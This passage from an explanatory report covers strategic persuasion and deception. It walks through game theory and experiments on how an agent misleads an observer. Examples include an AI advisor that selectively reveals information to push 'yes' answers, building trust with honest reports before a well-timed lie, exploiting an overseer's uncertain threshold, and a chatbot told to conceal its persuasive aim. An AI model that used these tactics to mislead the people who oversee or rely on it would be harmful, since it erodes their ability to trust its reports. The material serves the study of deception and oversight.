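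When their priors differ, the agent can exploit her disagreement with the observer about how often each test result will occur. The disagreement doesn't give her any new kinds of evidence. Alonso and Câmara show that, given the two priors, one party's belief after any result determines the other's, whatever the test. They also find that when the observer's action depends only on an expected value and there are at least three possible states, an agent can gain in this way from almost any pair of differing priors.

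The politician's real gain in this example depends on whose prior is accurate, which the example doesn't specify. If the bureaucrat's prior is accurate, she gains nothing from the study, because his effort will average 1.7 whatever study she orders. His effort will average 1.8 only if her prior is accurate.

A wrong prior can also help the observer, as it did the pessimistic hospital. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) describes a company that cares only whether a planned factory is profitable, advised by a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. The factory has a 30% chance of being both profitable and sustainable, and a 10% chance of being profitable but unsustainable. If the company knows these odds, it makes the right decision 60% of the time under the consultant's best policy, the same as if it always cancelled.

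Now suppose the company knows how common profit and sustainability each are but treats them as unrelated. It puts the chance of both at only 26%, so a recommendation to go ahead persuades it less. To stay convincing, the consultant has to recommend 93% of the profitable but unsustainable projects instead of half, and the company is right 64% of the time. Senkov and Kerman show that the mistake helps exactly when it makes the company underestimate how often its interests agree with the consultant's. Otherwise, it can do harm.

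### When the agent doesn't know what will convince the observer

The surgeon can design the weakest sufficient test only if she knows the hospital's threshold. If she is unsure of it, the graph of her payoff is no longer a step. Its height at each belief is the probability that the threshold is at or below that belief. The table gives her best test for several views of the threshold. These original calculations use a prior of 0.3 and assume that her view is accurate.

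| What the surgeon believes about the threshold | Her best test | Approvals | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | A pass raises belief to 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | A pass raises belief to 0.6 | 50% | 20% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | All tests are equally good | 30% | 0 to 21% |
| Skewed towards strictness, average 0.67 | One that reveals everything | 30% | 0 |
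| Skewed towards leniency, average 0.33 | None | 51% | 36% |

In the second row she plans for the strictest possible threshold, because the higher chance of satisfying the hospital outweighs the smaller number of passes. In the third row the graph is a straight line. The hospital approves 30% of such surgeons whichever test she chooses, so she can't gain from persuasion. She may still not be candid, because she has no reason to prefer one test to another. If she reveals nothing, 21% of all surgeons are unsafe and are approved anyway.

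In the fourth row, the chance that a belief *μ* is enough for the hospital is *μ*². This graph is convex, so full disclosure is her best choice. With no evidence, she would have only a 9% chance of approval. In the last row, the chance is 1 − (1 − *μ*)². This graph is concave, so she does best to disclose nothing and hope that the hospital's threshold is low. Keeping the threshold secret therefore protects an observer better only if the agent suspects that the threshold is high, which matters when an overseer is deciding whether to publish its threshold.

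The agent may be equally unsure of the observer's prior. Kosterina studies this problem for a company designing an experiment to win over a drug regulator. The company assumes that the regulator holds whichever prior, from a set of possible priors, is worst for the company. If the surgeon reasoned this way and thought the hospital's prior might be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, she would prepare for 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, her test would pass one unsafe surgeon in nine. If the hospital's prior was actually 0.3 and accurate, 8% of all surgeons would be unsafe but approved, compared with 30% if she had designed the test for a prior of 0.3.

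*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) considers an agent that knows the observer's payoffs only to within a narrow margin and plans either for the worst case or to minimize regret. In almost all cases, the agent does nearly as well as if it knew the payoffs exactly. For example, a surgeon who thinks the threshold might be 0.51 instead of 0.5 can design for 0.51 and still expect approval 59% of the time.

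Gradwohl and colleagues also give an exception. A job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or not, and values a long contract at 1 and a short one at 0.1. The recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts even when he is certain that she is qualified. If he slightly prefers the long one, she can prove her qualifications and get an expected value of 0.5. If he even slightly prefers the short one, no evidence will get her a long contract, and her expected value is below 0.1.

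A private source protects the observer more reliably. Suppose the hospital, with a threshold of 0.5, also hears from a former colleague of the surgeon, who is right 80% of the time about whether she is safe. The surgeon knows how accurate he is but not what he will say. By an original calculation, her best test now gets her approved in 43% of all cases, and in 17% she is approved but unsafe, compared with 60% and 30% without the colleague. The hospital still gets no benefit from her test, because if it relied on the colleague alone, it would approve fewer safe surgeons and fewer unsafe ones, and the two changes would cancel out exactly.

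An agent that doesn't know how accurate such a source is can find out by trial and error. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, imagine an online shop whose customers all consult a review site that the shop can't see. The shop varies what it reveals and watches how many customers buy. Sudden changes in the share of buyers show where the reviews tip the decision. Over *T* rounds, the shop's total shortfall from the best possible policy grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the limit on its average shortfall halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. This is slow, and it works only if the review site never changes how it operates and the shop knows the customers' prior and payoffs. But under these conditions, an observer who keeps using the same secret source gradually loses the benefit of secrecy.

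### One message about many questions

The observers so far have had a single decision to make. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI system that advises a person on *n* yes-or-no questions at once. The person wants to get as many right as possible, while the AI wants as many "yes" answers as possible. As in the prosecutor's case, the AI sees the truth and commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, choosing the rule that is best for itself. The person can always ignore the advice, so it never leaves them worse off on average. Yachbes and Tardos ask how much it can help.

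If the answers are independent under the prior, the person gains nothing, because the AI can treat each question as a separate trial and he is in the judge's position in each.

When the answers are related, a message that is ideal for one question may reveal too much about another, so the person can learn something useful. Yachbes and Tardos prove that this information removes at most half of the errors he would have made with his prior alone. Since he could already expect to get at least half the questions right, his score rises by a factor of at most 3/2.

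The proof starts from a trade-off between correct answers and "yes" answers. Each question scores one point if the person answers correctly and one if the person answers "yes". The total can't exceed one when the true answer is no, or two when it is yes, so the more "yes" answers the AI secures, the fewer answers can be correct. The AI can always secure a good number of "yes" answers by drawing a decoy set of answers at random from the prior and showing the person both the decoy and the truth, without saying which is which. The person then does well to answer "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's best rule must secure at least as many "yes" answers as this one, which limits how many answers the person can get right.

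The limit is tighter when the answers are nearly independent under the prior. If every combination of answers is at least 95% as probable as it would be under independence, the person gains at most 5 correct answers in 100 questions.

Yachbes and Tardos also construct a prior over six questions with which the person gets 3.1 right on his own and 3.9 with the AI's advice, a factor of 1.26. The AI gets him to answer "yes" to five of the six, although "yes" is the correct answer to only 2.9 on average. The largest possible factor is between 1.26 and 1.5, but they leave its exact value open. Related answers don't guarantee a gain, however. If all six questions always had the same answer, they would amount to a single question, and the person would again learn nothing of use.

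## Laboratory games in which the share of honest agents is varied

Reputation theory predicts how often agents will mislead an observer for any given share of honest agents. Experimenters can set that share by paying some subjects in a way that makes them prefer honesty, or by replacing them with computers that always tell the truth. They then announce the proportion to everyone else. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, began this line of work with a lending game.

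### Borrowers who repay to get the next loan

In one game, a borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows how the borrower treated the earlier ones and decides whether to make a loan, which the borrower then repays or defaults on. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, lists the payoffs for one version. A lender gains 40 if the borrower repays, loses 100 if she defaults, and gets 10 if he refuses the loan. Most borrowers get 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 without a loan, so they would default in a single round. The other 33% have payoffs that favor repaying, and the lenders know this percentage.

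With these payoffs, a lender should lend only if he thinks the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or 79%. The game has the same structure as the chain-store game, so with *n* rounds left, lenders should lend if their probability that the borrower is honest is above 0.79ⁿ. If that probability starts at 33%, a borrower who would rather default should repay in the first three rounds, default about one time in five in the fourth, and default increasingly often after that.

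Camerer and Weigelt's subjects played the eight-round game dozens of times per session, and after some practice they behaved roughly as the theory predicted. Defaults became more common as the final round approached, though some lenders made loans even after seeing a default. The main discrepancy was that borrowers repaid for longer, and more often, than predicted.

Camerer and Weigelt explained this with a *homemade prior*. Lenders may suspect that some borrowers will repay even though their payoffs favour default, whatever the experimenter has announced. If lenders expect this of 17% of such borrowers, they start with a 44% probability that a borrower is honest instead of 33%, and the first defaults should come in the fifth round instead of the fourth.

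To estimate the homemade prior, the experimenters found the first round with a substantial number of defaults and calculated the initial belief that would make defaulting start then, at that rate. Three sessions with 33% honest borrowers and three with 10% both gave estimates close to 17%. Later sessions had no honest borrowers, and their lenders had never heard of such a type, but these also gave about 17%. The agreement is striking, but each estimate rests on a single round of play.

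### A prior that changes with the payoffs

In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) first used Camerer and Weigelt's original payoffs and obtained much the same results. They then tested the theory by making default less profitable for the borrower.

Oddly, the theory predicts that if default paid 100 instead of 150, borrowers would default as often as before but get fewer loans. Once defaults begin, a borrower should default just often enough to keep lenders indifferent about lending, so her default rate depends on the lenders' payoffs, which had not changed. Lenders should lend just often enough to keep her indifferent between defaulting now and repaying in the hope of another loan. With the original payoffs, they should lend 64% of the time after a repayment. With the lower payoff from default, a smaller reward would offset the temptation, so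 they should lend only 44% of the time.

The subjects' behaviour contradicted both predictions. It changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory required, and Ochs and Neral found that no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt used could reconcile the behaviour with the theory. The prior they estimated from their own sessions also differed in size from Camerer and Weigelt's.

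Schmidt reanalysed both data sets using every round instead of one, again leaving out the first third of each session as practice. Schmidt used a statistical model that allowed for random mistakes to find the homemade prior that best fitted all these rounds.

| Sessions | Homemade prior, sessions pooled | Range across single sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 20% | 19–55% |
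| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest borrowers | 19% | 9–31% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest borrowers | 7% | 7–21% |
| Ochs and Neral, original payoffs | 6% | 5–11% |
| Ochs and Neral, default less profitable | 30% | 27–33% |

The theory clearly fits better when it allows for some extra trust. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the theory with no homemade prior did worse than a model in which everyone tossed a coin. Across all 15 sessions, Schmidt could reject the theory without homemade priors in 14 and the version with them in only four. The size of the prior varies much more than the original estimate of 17% suggested, so an estimate from one experiment predicts the prior in the next one poorly.

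Only the borrower's payoffs changed between the last two rows, yet the estimate rose from 6% to 30%. Schmidt suspects that the estimate reflects some other persistent departure from the theory. Lenders' beliefs may also have really changed, with good reason, because a mild dislike of defaulting might keep a borrower honest when she would gain little by defaulting but not when she would gain a lot. The share of honest people would then depend on the temptation they face, and an observer would need a different prior for each level of temptation.

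The lenders' extra trust may also have been accurate. Schmidt fitted another version of the model in which the share of borrowers who behaved honestly even when dishonesty paid more had to equal the share that lenders expected. This version was also consistent with the data in 11 of the 15 sessions.

The chain store experiments point to similar doubts about announced priors. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had subjects play a game in which a monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. Some monopolists were strong and others weak, as in Kreps and Wilson's model. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists. In theory, fighting is pointless if everyone is certain that the monopolist is weak, so either the entrants weren't certain or the monopolists thought they weren't.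 However, the detailed results conflict with several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions, and according to Schmidt, homemade priors would not remove the conflict.

All these homemade priors are inferred from what people did, and they depend on the theory used to infer them. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) describes a more direct approach. The experimenters first had people play single rounds to see how many behave honestly or aggressively when they have no reputation to protect. They then used those shares to model 28 sessions of eight-period games. They also asked subjects what they believed, and the answers were extremely accurate but only weakly correlated with the beliefs the model attributed to the same people. A homemade prior that makes an equilibrium fit may therefore be quite different from what the lenders would have said they believed.

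### Twenty reports, one of which matters most

A borrower gains in every round in which lenders take her for an honest type. The double agent in the earlier examples gains from trust only when she betrays it. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game of that kind, with the Red Orchestra in mind. (The German deception in that case didn't quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, managed to get word to Moscow.)

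The task repeats the general's problem twenty times. In each period the truth is either 0 or 1. The observer hears the agent's message and chooses a number between 0 and 1, and his loss is again the square of the difference between that number and the truth. He then learns whether the message was true. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

In the standard version, ten observers faced eight human agents, all with hostile payoffs, and two machines that always told the truth. Participants played five games of twenty periods each. Each observer faced the same agent throughout a game, and everyone was rematched between games. Observers knew that 20% of agents were truthful machines and that human agents lied about half the time, but they weren't told what the human agents wanted. Each human agent had to tell between nine and eleven lies over the twenty periods, but could choose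 when. The experiment therefore measures how people time their lies, and provides little evidence of how willing they are to lie.

The tactic of interest is to tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 20 are machines and 80 are hostile. If more than 20 of the hostile agents used this tactic, most fifth-period messages from agents with a clean record would be false. Observers who understood this would do the opposite of what they heard, and the hostile agents would do better to tell the truth. In equilibrium, then, at most 20 of the 80 can use it, or 25%. In general, if α is the share of truthful machines, the limit is

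α / (1 − α)

The equilibrium rate is lower than this limit. At the limit, the fifth message from an agent with a clean record would be right exactly half the time, so the observer would ignore it, and a hostile agent would gain nothing from having told four helpful truths. In equilibrium, a hostile agent does equally well by lying earlier or by waiting until the fifth period. If 20% of agents are machines, this happens when 14% of hostile agents wait.

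| Version | Limit, α/(1 − α) | Equilibrium rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20% machines | 25% | 14% | 28% |
| 10% machines | 11% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Observers know what human agents want | 25% | 14% | 19% |
| Play ends after the fifth period | 25% | 14% | 5% |

In the standard version, twice as many hostile agents used the tactic as the theory predicts, and slightly more than the limit allows. Halving the share of machines should have roughly halved the rate, but it hardly changed. When 10% of agents were machines, there were more than two deceivers for every machine, so in the fifth period an observer who heard from an agent with a clean record should have leaned strongly towards the opposite of the message. Doubling the weight of the fifth period should have made the tactic more common, but it became less common.

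The tactic also worked better than lying earlier. An observer with no informant would lose 2.25 over the first five periods by choosing one-half each time. Agents who used the tactic raised the observer's average loss to 3.61, while those who lied earlier raised it to 2.92. In equilibrium the two averages would be equal, since otherwise the early liars would switch to the tactic.

### Observers who know how often agents lie, but not when

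An observer who worked out the equilibrium would trust an agent with a clean record more and more for four periods, and then abruptly trust her less. Ettinger and Jehiel think most people instead reason like the general who assumed double agents lie at random. These people know that human agents lie half the time overall, and apply that rate to every period.

For such an observer, each true message halves the odds that the agent is human. The odds start at 4 to 1 and fall to 1 to 4 after four true messages. He is then 80% sure that the agent is a machine, and since he expects a human to tell the truth half the time, he is 90% sure that the fifth message will be true.

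| Period | Weight on the message in equilibrium | Weight if human agents seem to lie at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% |
| 4 | 92% | 83% |
| 5 (key period) | 65% | 90% |

The two observers differ little until the fifth period, which matters most. If the message in that period is a lie, the observer in equilibrium loses 2.1 and the other loses 4.1. The second observer knows how often human agents lie and is wrong only about when they do.

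On average, the real observers were more cautious than either column in the fourth period. They put a weight of about 67% on the first message and, if they had seen no lie, about 71% on the fifth. Given how the agents behaved, this was too little trust in the early periods and too much in the fifth. Of the observers who had seen no lie by the fifth period, 57% trusted the agent at least as much then as before, while 24% had trusted her more and more but became cautious in the key period. The cautious group did better by 0.79 over the first five periods.

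In another version, the experimenters asked observers in each period to estimate the chance that they were facing a machine. The trusting group found a true message in the fourth period just as informative as one in the fifth. The cautious group learned almost nothing from a true message in the fourth period and a great deal from one in the fifth. The cautious group was right, because hardly any hostile agent who had told the truth until then would lie in the fourth period, just before the important one.

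Ettinger and Jehiel build these two ways of thinking into an equilibrium of their own. A quarter of people reason fully, and the rest reason coarsely, whether they play agents or observers. A coarse agent doesn't see that her messages affect how much the observer will trust her later, so she lies at random. A fully rational agent always waits for the fifth period, because three observers in four will believe her. One random liar in 32 follows the same pattern by chance, so the expected rate is

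0.25 + 0.75/32 = 27%

The match with the observed 28% is not in itself evidence for the theory, because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one-quarter to fit it. The other results are better evidence. The same figure fits the 24% of observers who became cautious, and it predicts that caution would be worth 0.80 to them, almost exactly its actual value. It also predicts that deceivers would inflict a loss of 3.71, close to the actual 3.61. It is less accurate for agents who lied early, predicting a loss of 2.35 when they inflicted 2.92. After catching a lie, observers should have chosen one-half from then on, but many tried to guess the truth instead and did worse as a result.

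The theory also explains why the share of machines made little difference. With 10% machines, a coarse observer is still 64% sure after four true messages that he faces a machine, and puts a weight of 82% on the fifth. A rational agent therefore still does best by waiting. By the time the observer needed his initial scepticism, the agent had removed most of it through good conduct that required giving up little. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an online experiment, where attempts to deceive easily undermine trust, but an agent can build trust with consistent honesty and exploit it later.

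The version in which play ended after the fifth period fits neither theory. The fifteen later periods shouldn't affect the first five in the standard equilibrium, and in Ettinger and Jehiel's theory removing them should make the tactic only slightly less profitable. Yet only 5% of hostile agents used it, not much above the 3% that lying at random would produce. The lack of a quota of lies in this version can't explain the result, because when the experimenters dropped the quota from the twenty-period game, 28% of agents still used the tactic, and they lied 46% of the time in total. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game, or may be less inclined to expect naive trust when the important period is also the last. Neither suggestion has much evidence, and the gap between 28% and 5% is larger than any effect of the prior in the experiment.

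### What experience changes

In the standard version, the overall share of trusting observers was the same in the last game as in the first two. But in the last two games, 30% of observers who had already met a deceiver became cautious in the key period, compared with 3% of those who hadn't.

Experience mattered more when observers knew what human agents wanted. In that version, 60% of observers who had already met a deceiver were cautious in the last two games, compared with 17% of the others. In the first two games, the tactic was much more profitable than lying early, but the difference then disappeared. Being told that the agent was hostile did not protect inexperienced observers, but it seems to have helped them understand a betrayal after it happened.

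Experience may explain why people came much closer to equilibrium in the lending game. Camerer and Weigelt's subjects played dozens of games, while Ettinger and Jehiel's played five. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* likewise reports that most players were sophisticated and became more so with experience. Coarse reasoning is therefore most relevant when observers are new to a given kind of agent, or when each new observer learns only how often such agents have misbehaved.

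The 417 participants in the main versions were mostly undergraduates at one Paris university, who earned about €15 each. Students playing for such sums may think less carefully than an intelligence service would, though they had simpler rules, exact odds and immediate feedback on every message. The evidence on the prior itself comes from only three sessions with 10% machines, or 150 games, compared with 500 in the standard version.

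The experiment also covers only suspicious priors. With 10% or 20% honest agents, a hostile agent who meets a fully rational observer just once can't mislead him, because he ignores her. If 80% of agents were honest, the limit α/(1 − α) would be above one, and every hostile agent could wait for the key period even in equilibrium. Coarse and rational observers would then both be badly hurt, so how people reason would probably matter less. These sessions don't show whether the observed rate would stay near 28% or rise towards 100%.

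### When the experimenter doesn't choose the types

A machine that always tells the truth has a known type, and so, at least on paper, does a subject whose payoffs oppose the observer's. In other games, even an experimenter who sees every message can struggle to tell which agents meant to deceive. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) studied this problem in a preregistered experiment, *Who's the deceiver?*. The agent knows that one of two options pays the observer more and the other pays the agent more. She tells the observer which option is supposedly better for him, and he chooses without seeing the payoffs.

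An agent can mislead an observer with a lie if she expects him to believe her, or with the truth if she expects him to do the opposite of what she says. For example, a used-car seller who wants to sell the expensive car might truthfully call the cheap one a lemon. If she would earn more on the cheap one, she might say the same thing, hoping the buyer won't believe her. In an earlier experiment, Matthias Sutter asked agents which option they expected the observer to choose, and concluded that around 30% told the truth to deceive.

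Agents may also lie to the experimenter about what they expected. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues therefore had the same agents play a second game, in which the message alone determined the outcome. An agent who picks the selfish option there shows what she wants, whatever she says about her expectations. By this method, 62.5% of agents had tried to deceive in the first game, compared with 49.1% by the older method.

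The correction goes in both directions. About 40% of those who seemed to be deceiving with the truth were honest but expected nobody to believe them. About 70% of those who seemed to have lied for the observer's benefit had given a false excuse for a selfish lie. About a quarter of those who looked honest had probably hoped that the observer would distrust them. A count of false messages would therefore be a poor source for an observer's prior, because it would miss the agents who told the truth in the hope of being distrusted.

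Few observers in this experiment were as cautious about the message as its source warranted. Many followed it whichever option it recommended, and only about 9% said they had ignored it. Ettinger and Jehiel note that earlier one-period experiments had also found observers more credulous than theory predicts, and agents more truthful. Their own agents were not more truthful than predicted, perhaps because one side's gain was always the other's loss.

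### Agents who can commit to a rule

Persuasion theory assumes that agents can commit in advance to a rule for what they will report. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people respond to this power as the theory predicts. The observer had to guess the colour of a ball, and the agent wanted the guess to be red whatever the ball's colour. The agent first chose a reporting rule, and the experimenters varied the probability that she could revise it after seeing the ball.

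With greater commitment, the observer should learn more if the agent can lie, and less if she can only tell the truth or stay silent. When she can lie, the observer can learn nothing from her messages without commitment, so commitment lets her convey more. When she can't lie, she can hide nothing without commitment, because an observer who hears nothing should assume the worst. Commitment lets her withhold some bad news without arousing as much suspicion.

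Subjects' behaviour moved in the predicted direction in both cases, which is considerable support for a demanding theory. But some agents did not account for how firmly they were committed. They revealed too much when they could only withhold the truth and too little when they could lie. With full commitment, observers should learn the same amount under either rule, because the agent can reach the same result with both. In practice, observers learned more when agents could not lie.

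## What people do when told about a source's motives

In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, inexperienced observers believed a well-timed lie even when they knew that the human agents were hostile. Regulators still rely heavily on telling people about a source's motives. Virtually all policies against conflicts of interest include disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure protects people only if it reduces the source's ability to mislead them. Experimenters measure this ability by the share of lies people believe, or by how far a source can shift people's estimates, choices or attitudes.

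### Judging who is lying

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch or listen to speakers, some of whom are lying, and decide whether to believe each one. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of the true statements and catching 47% of the lies.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes this tendency to believe people, whether or not they are honest, as *truth bias*. It makes a judge's accuracy depend on whom she happens to be judging. Levine and Hee Sun Park put this into a formula:

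accuracy = (share of truths believed × share of messages that are true) + (share of lies caught × share of messages that are lies)

Accuracy therefore rises linearly with the share of honest messages. At the average rates above, a judge with the same skill is right 50% of the time when one message in five is honest and 58% of the time when four in five are. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied this share in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. They found a linear effect in all three, both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched.

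The formula assumes that people believe the same share of lies in every population, but a judge who knows that most speakers are lying should believe fewer of them. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful, and recorded the raters' opinions moment by moment. The figure affected these opinions early in each statement, but all three groups came to lean towards belief as the speaker went on. In their final verdicts, raters who expected mostly truths leaned towards belief, but those who expected mostly lies did not lean towards disbelief. The lenders with homemade priors likewise behaved as if borrowers were more honest than the experimenters had announced.

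### Suspicion is not discrimination

A judge who becomes more suspicious will catch more liars, but she will also accuse more honest people. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate this effect from skill at telling the two apart. In this theory, each speaker gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, which is slightly stronger on average for liars, though the two groups overlap heavily. The judge says "liar" whenever the impression exceeds a cutoff, called the *criterion*. Her *discrimination* is the distance between the average impressions that liars and honest speakers make on her. Suspicion lowers the criterion but doesn't change her discrimination.

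If impressions of honesty follow bell curves, the average judge's rates imply that the averages for lies and truths are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. With so small a gap, a judge suspicious enough to catch 75% of lies would also reject 68% of truths. The table, calculated for this report, compares this suspicious judge with the average judge and with someone who believes everybody.

| Share of messages that are true | Average judge is right | Suspicious judge is right | Someone who believes everybody is right |
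|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 66% | 20% |
| 50% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| 80% | 58% | 41% | 80% |

Suspicion makes judges more accurate when most people lie and less accurate when most are honest. But a judge could be right 80% of the time by disbelieving everybody when 80% of messages are lies, or by believing everybody when only 20% are. Because judges are so poor at telling lies from truths, knowing the share of liars helps them much more than studying the speakers. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion for a single speaker. Judges label 47% of lies as lies, but they also label 39% of truths as lies, so a hunch that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If one message in five is a lie, the hunch should raise the judge's estimate of the chance that a message is a lie from 20% to 23%.

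Police training and experience seem to lower the threshold for judging a suspect deceitful. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario a video of eight suspects who denied a crime, four of them guilty. Forty students also watched the video, half of them after training in interrogation techniques. The investigators knew only that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying. Training and experience made people more likely to call a suspect deceitful, but no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. The investigators were also more confident than the students.

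The investigators might have been expecting lies or expecting guilt, which are hard to separate when suspects deny a crime, because a guilty suspect's denial is a lie. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) separated the two by using confessions. Ten prison inmates confessed on tape, five to crimes they had committed and five to crimes they had not. The judges were 57 investigators and 61 students. Both groups believed about 63% of the true confessions, but the investigators also believed 67% of the false ones, compared with 46% for the students. The investigators readily believed suspects who said they were guilty, so their bias was towards guilt. Overall, the investigators were right 48% of the time and the students 59%.

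The investigators may have applied a prior that is sensible in police work, where false confessions are probably much rarer than in this experiment. Kassin and colleagues therefore told a new group of 20 investigators and 21 students that exactly half of the confessions were false. These investigators believed 52% of the confessions, compared with 65% before, so the information corrected the bias. But they believed 50% of the true confessions and 53% of the false ones, which is no better than chance, and they were still more confident than the students.

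Accuracy rose to 48%, from 42% among investigators who had watched the same videos in the first experiment, and with so few participants a modest improvement is hard to rule out. Knowing the correct overall rate of false confessions still could not help participants identify the five false ones.

Changing the evidence had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, people who only heard the confessions were right 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those who also saw the speakers. Many of the visual signs that police learn to look for, such as an averted gaze, have little to do with lying. Levine reports that merely watching someone answer questions makes observers more inclined to believe him but no more accurate, and that well-chosen questions can improve accuracy. In everyday life, people discover most lies later, from a confession or evidence that contradicts what they heard.

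### Advisers who disclose a conflict

An observer who is told what a particular source stands to gain has something more useful than a general suspicion, but the source may react to the disclosure. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had looked at it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Disclosing this incentive led the advisers to exaggerate more, and people still discounted the biased advice by less than they should have.

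Suppose that disclosing an adviser's incentives leads her to add another $4 to her figure, but leads her listener to subtract only another $2. His estimate is then $2 further from the truth than it would have been without the disclosure.

In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, the agent also exaggerates somewhat more when the market is surer of the agent's motive. But the market in the model subtracts the average distortion in full, whereas the listeners in the coin experiment subtracted too little.

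Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser may expect the listener to discount her figure and raise it to compensate, or she may feel entitled to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Their paper *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms. Both require the adviser to know that the listener is aware of her conflict of interest. A listener who learned about the conflict without the adviser's knowledge could discount her advice and avoid the extra exaggeration.

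Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how serious the problem is, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They consider even disclosed conflicts dangerous in medicine. A surgeon who earns more by operating may sincerely believe that her patient needs the operation. The patient will find no signs of lying, and he can't tell from the disclosure how much her income has affected her judgment.

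In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reason to care about their reputations. Their experiment also used jars of coins, and each adviser gained by making a particular jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### How investors treat conflicted analysts

Stock analysts tend to be too optimistic, particularly about companies that do business with their own employers. An analyst is *affiliated* if, for example, her bank has underwritten the company's shares. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to see which investors allowed for this optimism, comparing large trades, which mostly come from institutions, with small ones, which mostly come from individuals.

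| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | No unusual trading | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No unusual trading |
| Positive, from an affiliated analyst | Discount it more | Treat it like any other |

The large traders corrected for analysts' general optimism, treating "buy" as no news and "hold" as bad news. They corrected further for affiliated analysts, who had a stronger motive to be optimistic. The small traders made neither correction and took the recommendations literally, much like the credulous investors in Kartik and colleagues' model. Their trading led to abnormally low returns.

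These data show real losses, which the coin experiments can't, but the reason for the small traders' behaviour is less clear. The underwriter's name is printed on the prospectus, so small traders could have found out about the conflict. Some may not have known about it, and others may have known but failed to adjust for it. Better disclosure would help only the first group. Large and small traders also differ in ways other than their beliefs about analysts, including how much time and money they can spend on their own research.

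### The same chatbot with three descriptions

Experimenters can keep a chatbot's conduct fixed more easily than a human adviser's, so that only people's beliefs about its motives change. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had people talk to a chatbot for mental health support. Before the conversation, the researchers told each person that the chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. Everyone used the same chatbot, but people who believed it cared found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

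The MIT writer Adam Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that most people believed the researchers when told the chatbot was caring, but fewer than half did when told it was manipulative. Similarly, Street and Richardson's raters did not keep to a suspicious prior for long. The descriptions of the chatbot affected how people talked to it as well as how they rated it, so an observer's prior can change the evidence she later sees. But the chatbot had no hidden aim, so the study can't show whether a more suspicious user would have been harder to mislead.

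### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

Several experiments from 2026 measure this directly, using chatbots that try to change people's minds. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this disclosure helps, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Each of 1,500 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for a fixed position, with instructions to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

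Without any disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. A second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label and moved 13.1 points, so the label made no real difference. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to conceal its aim, and moved 6.3 points.

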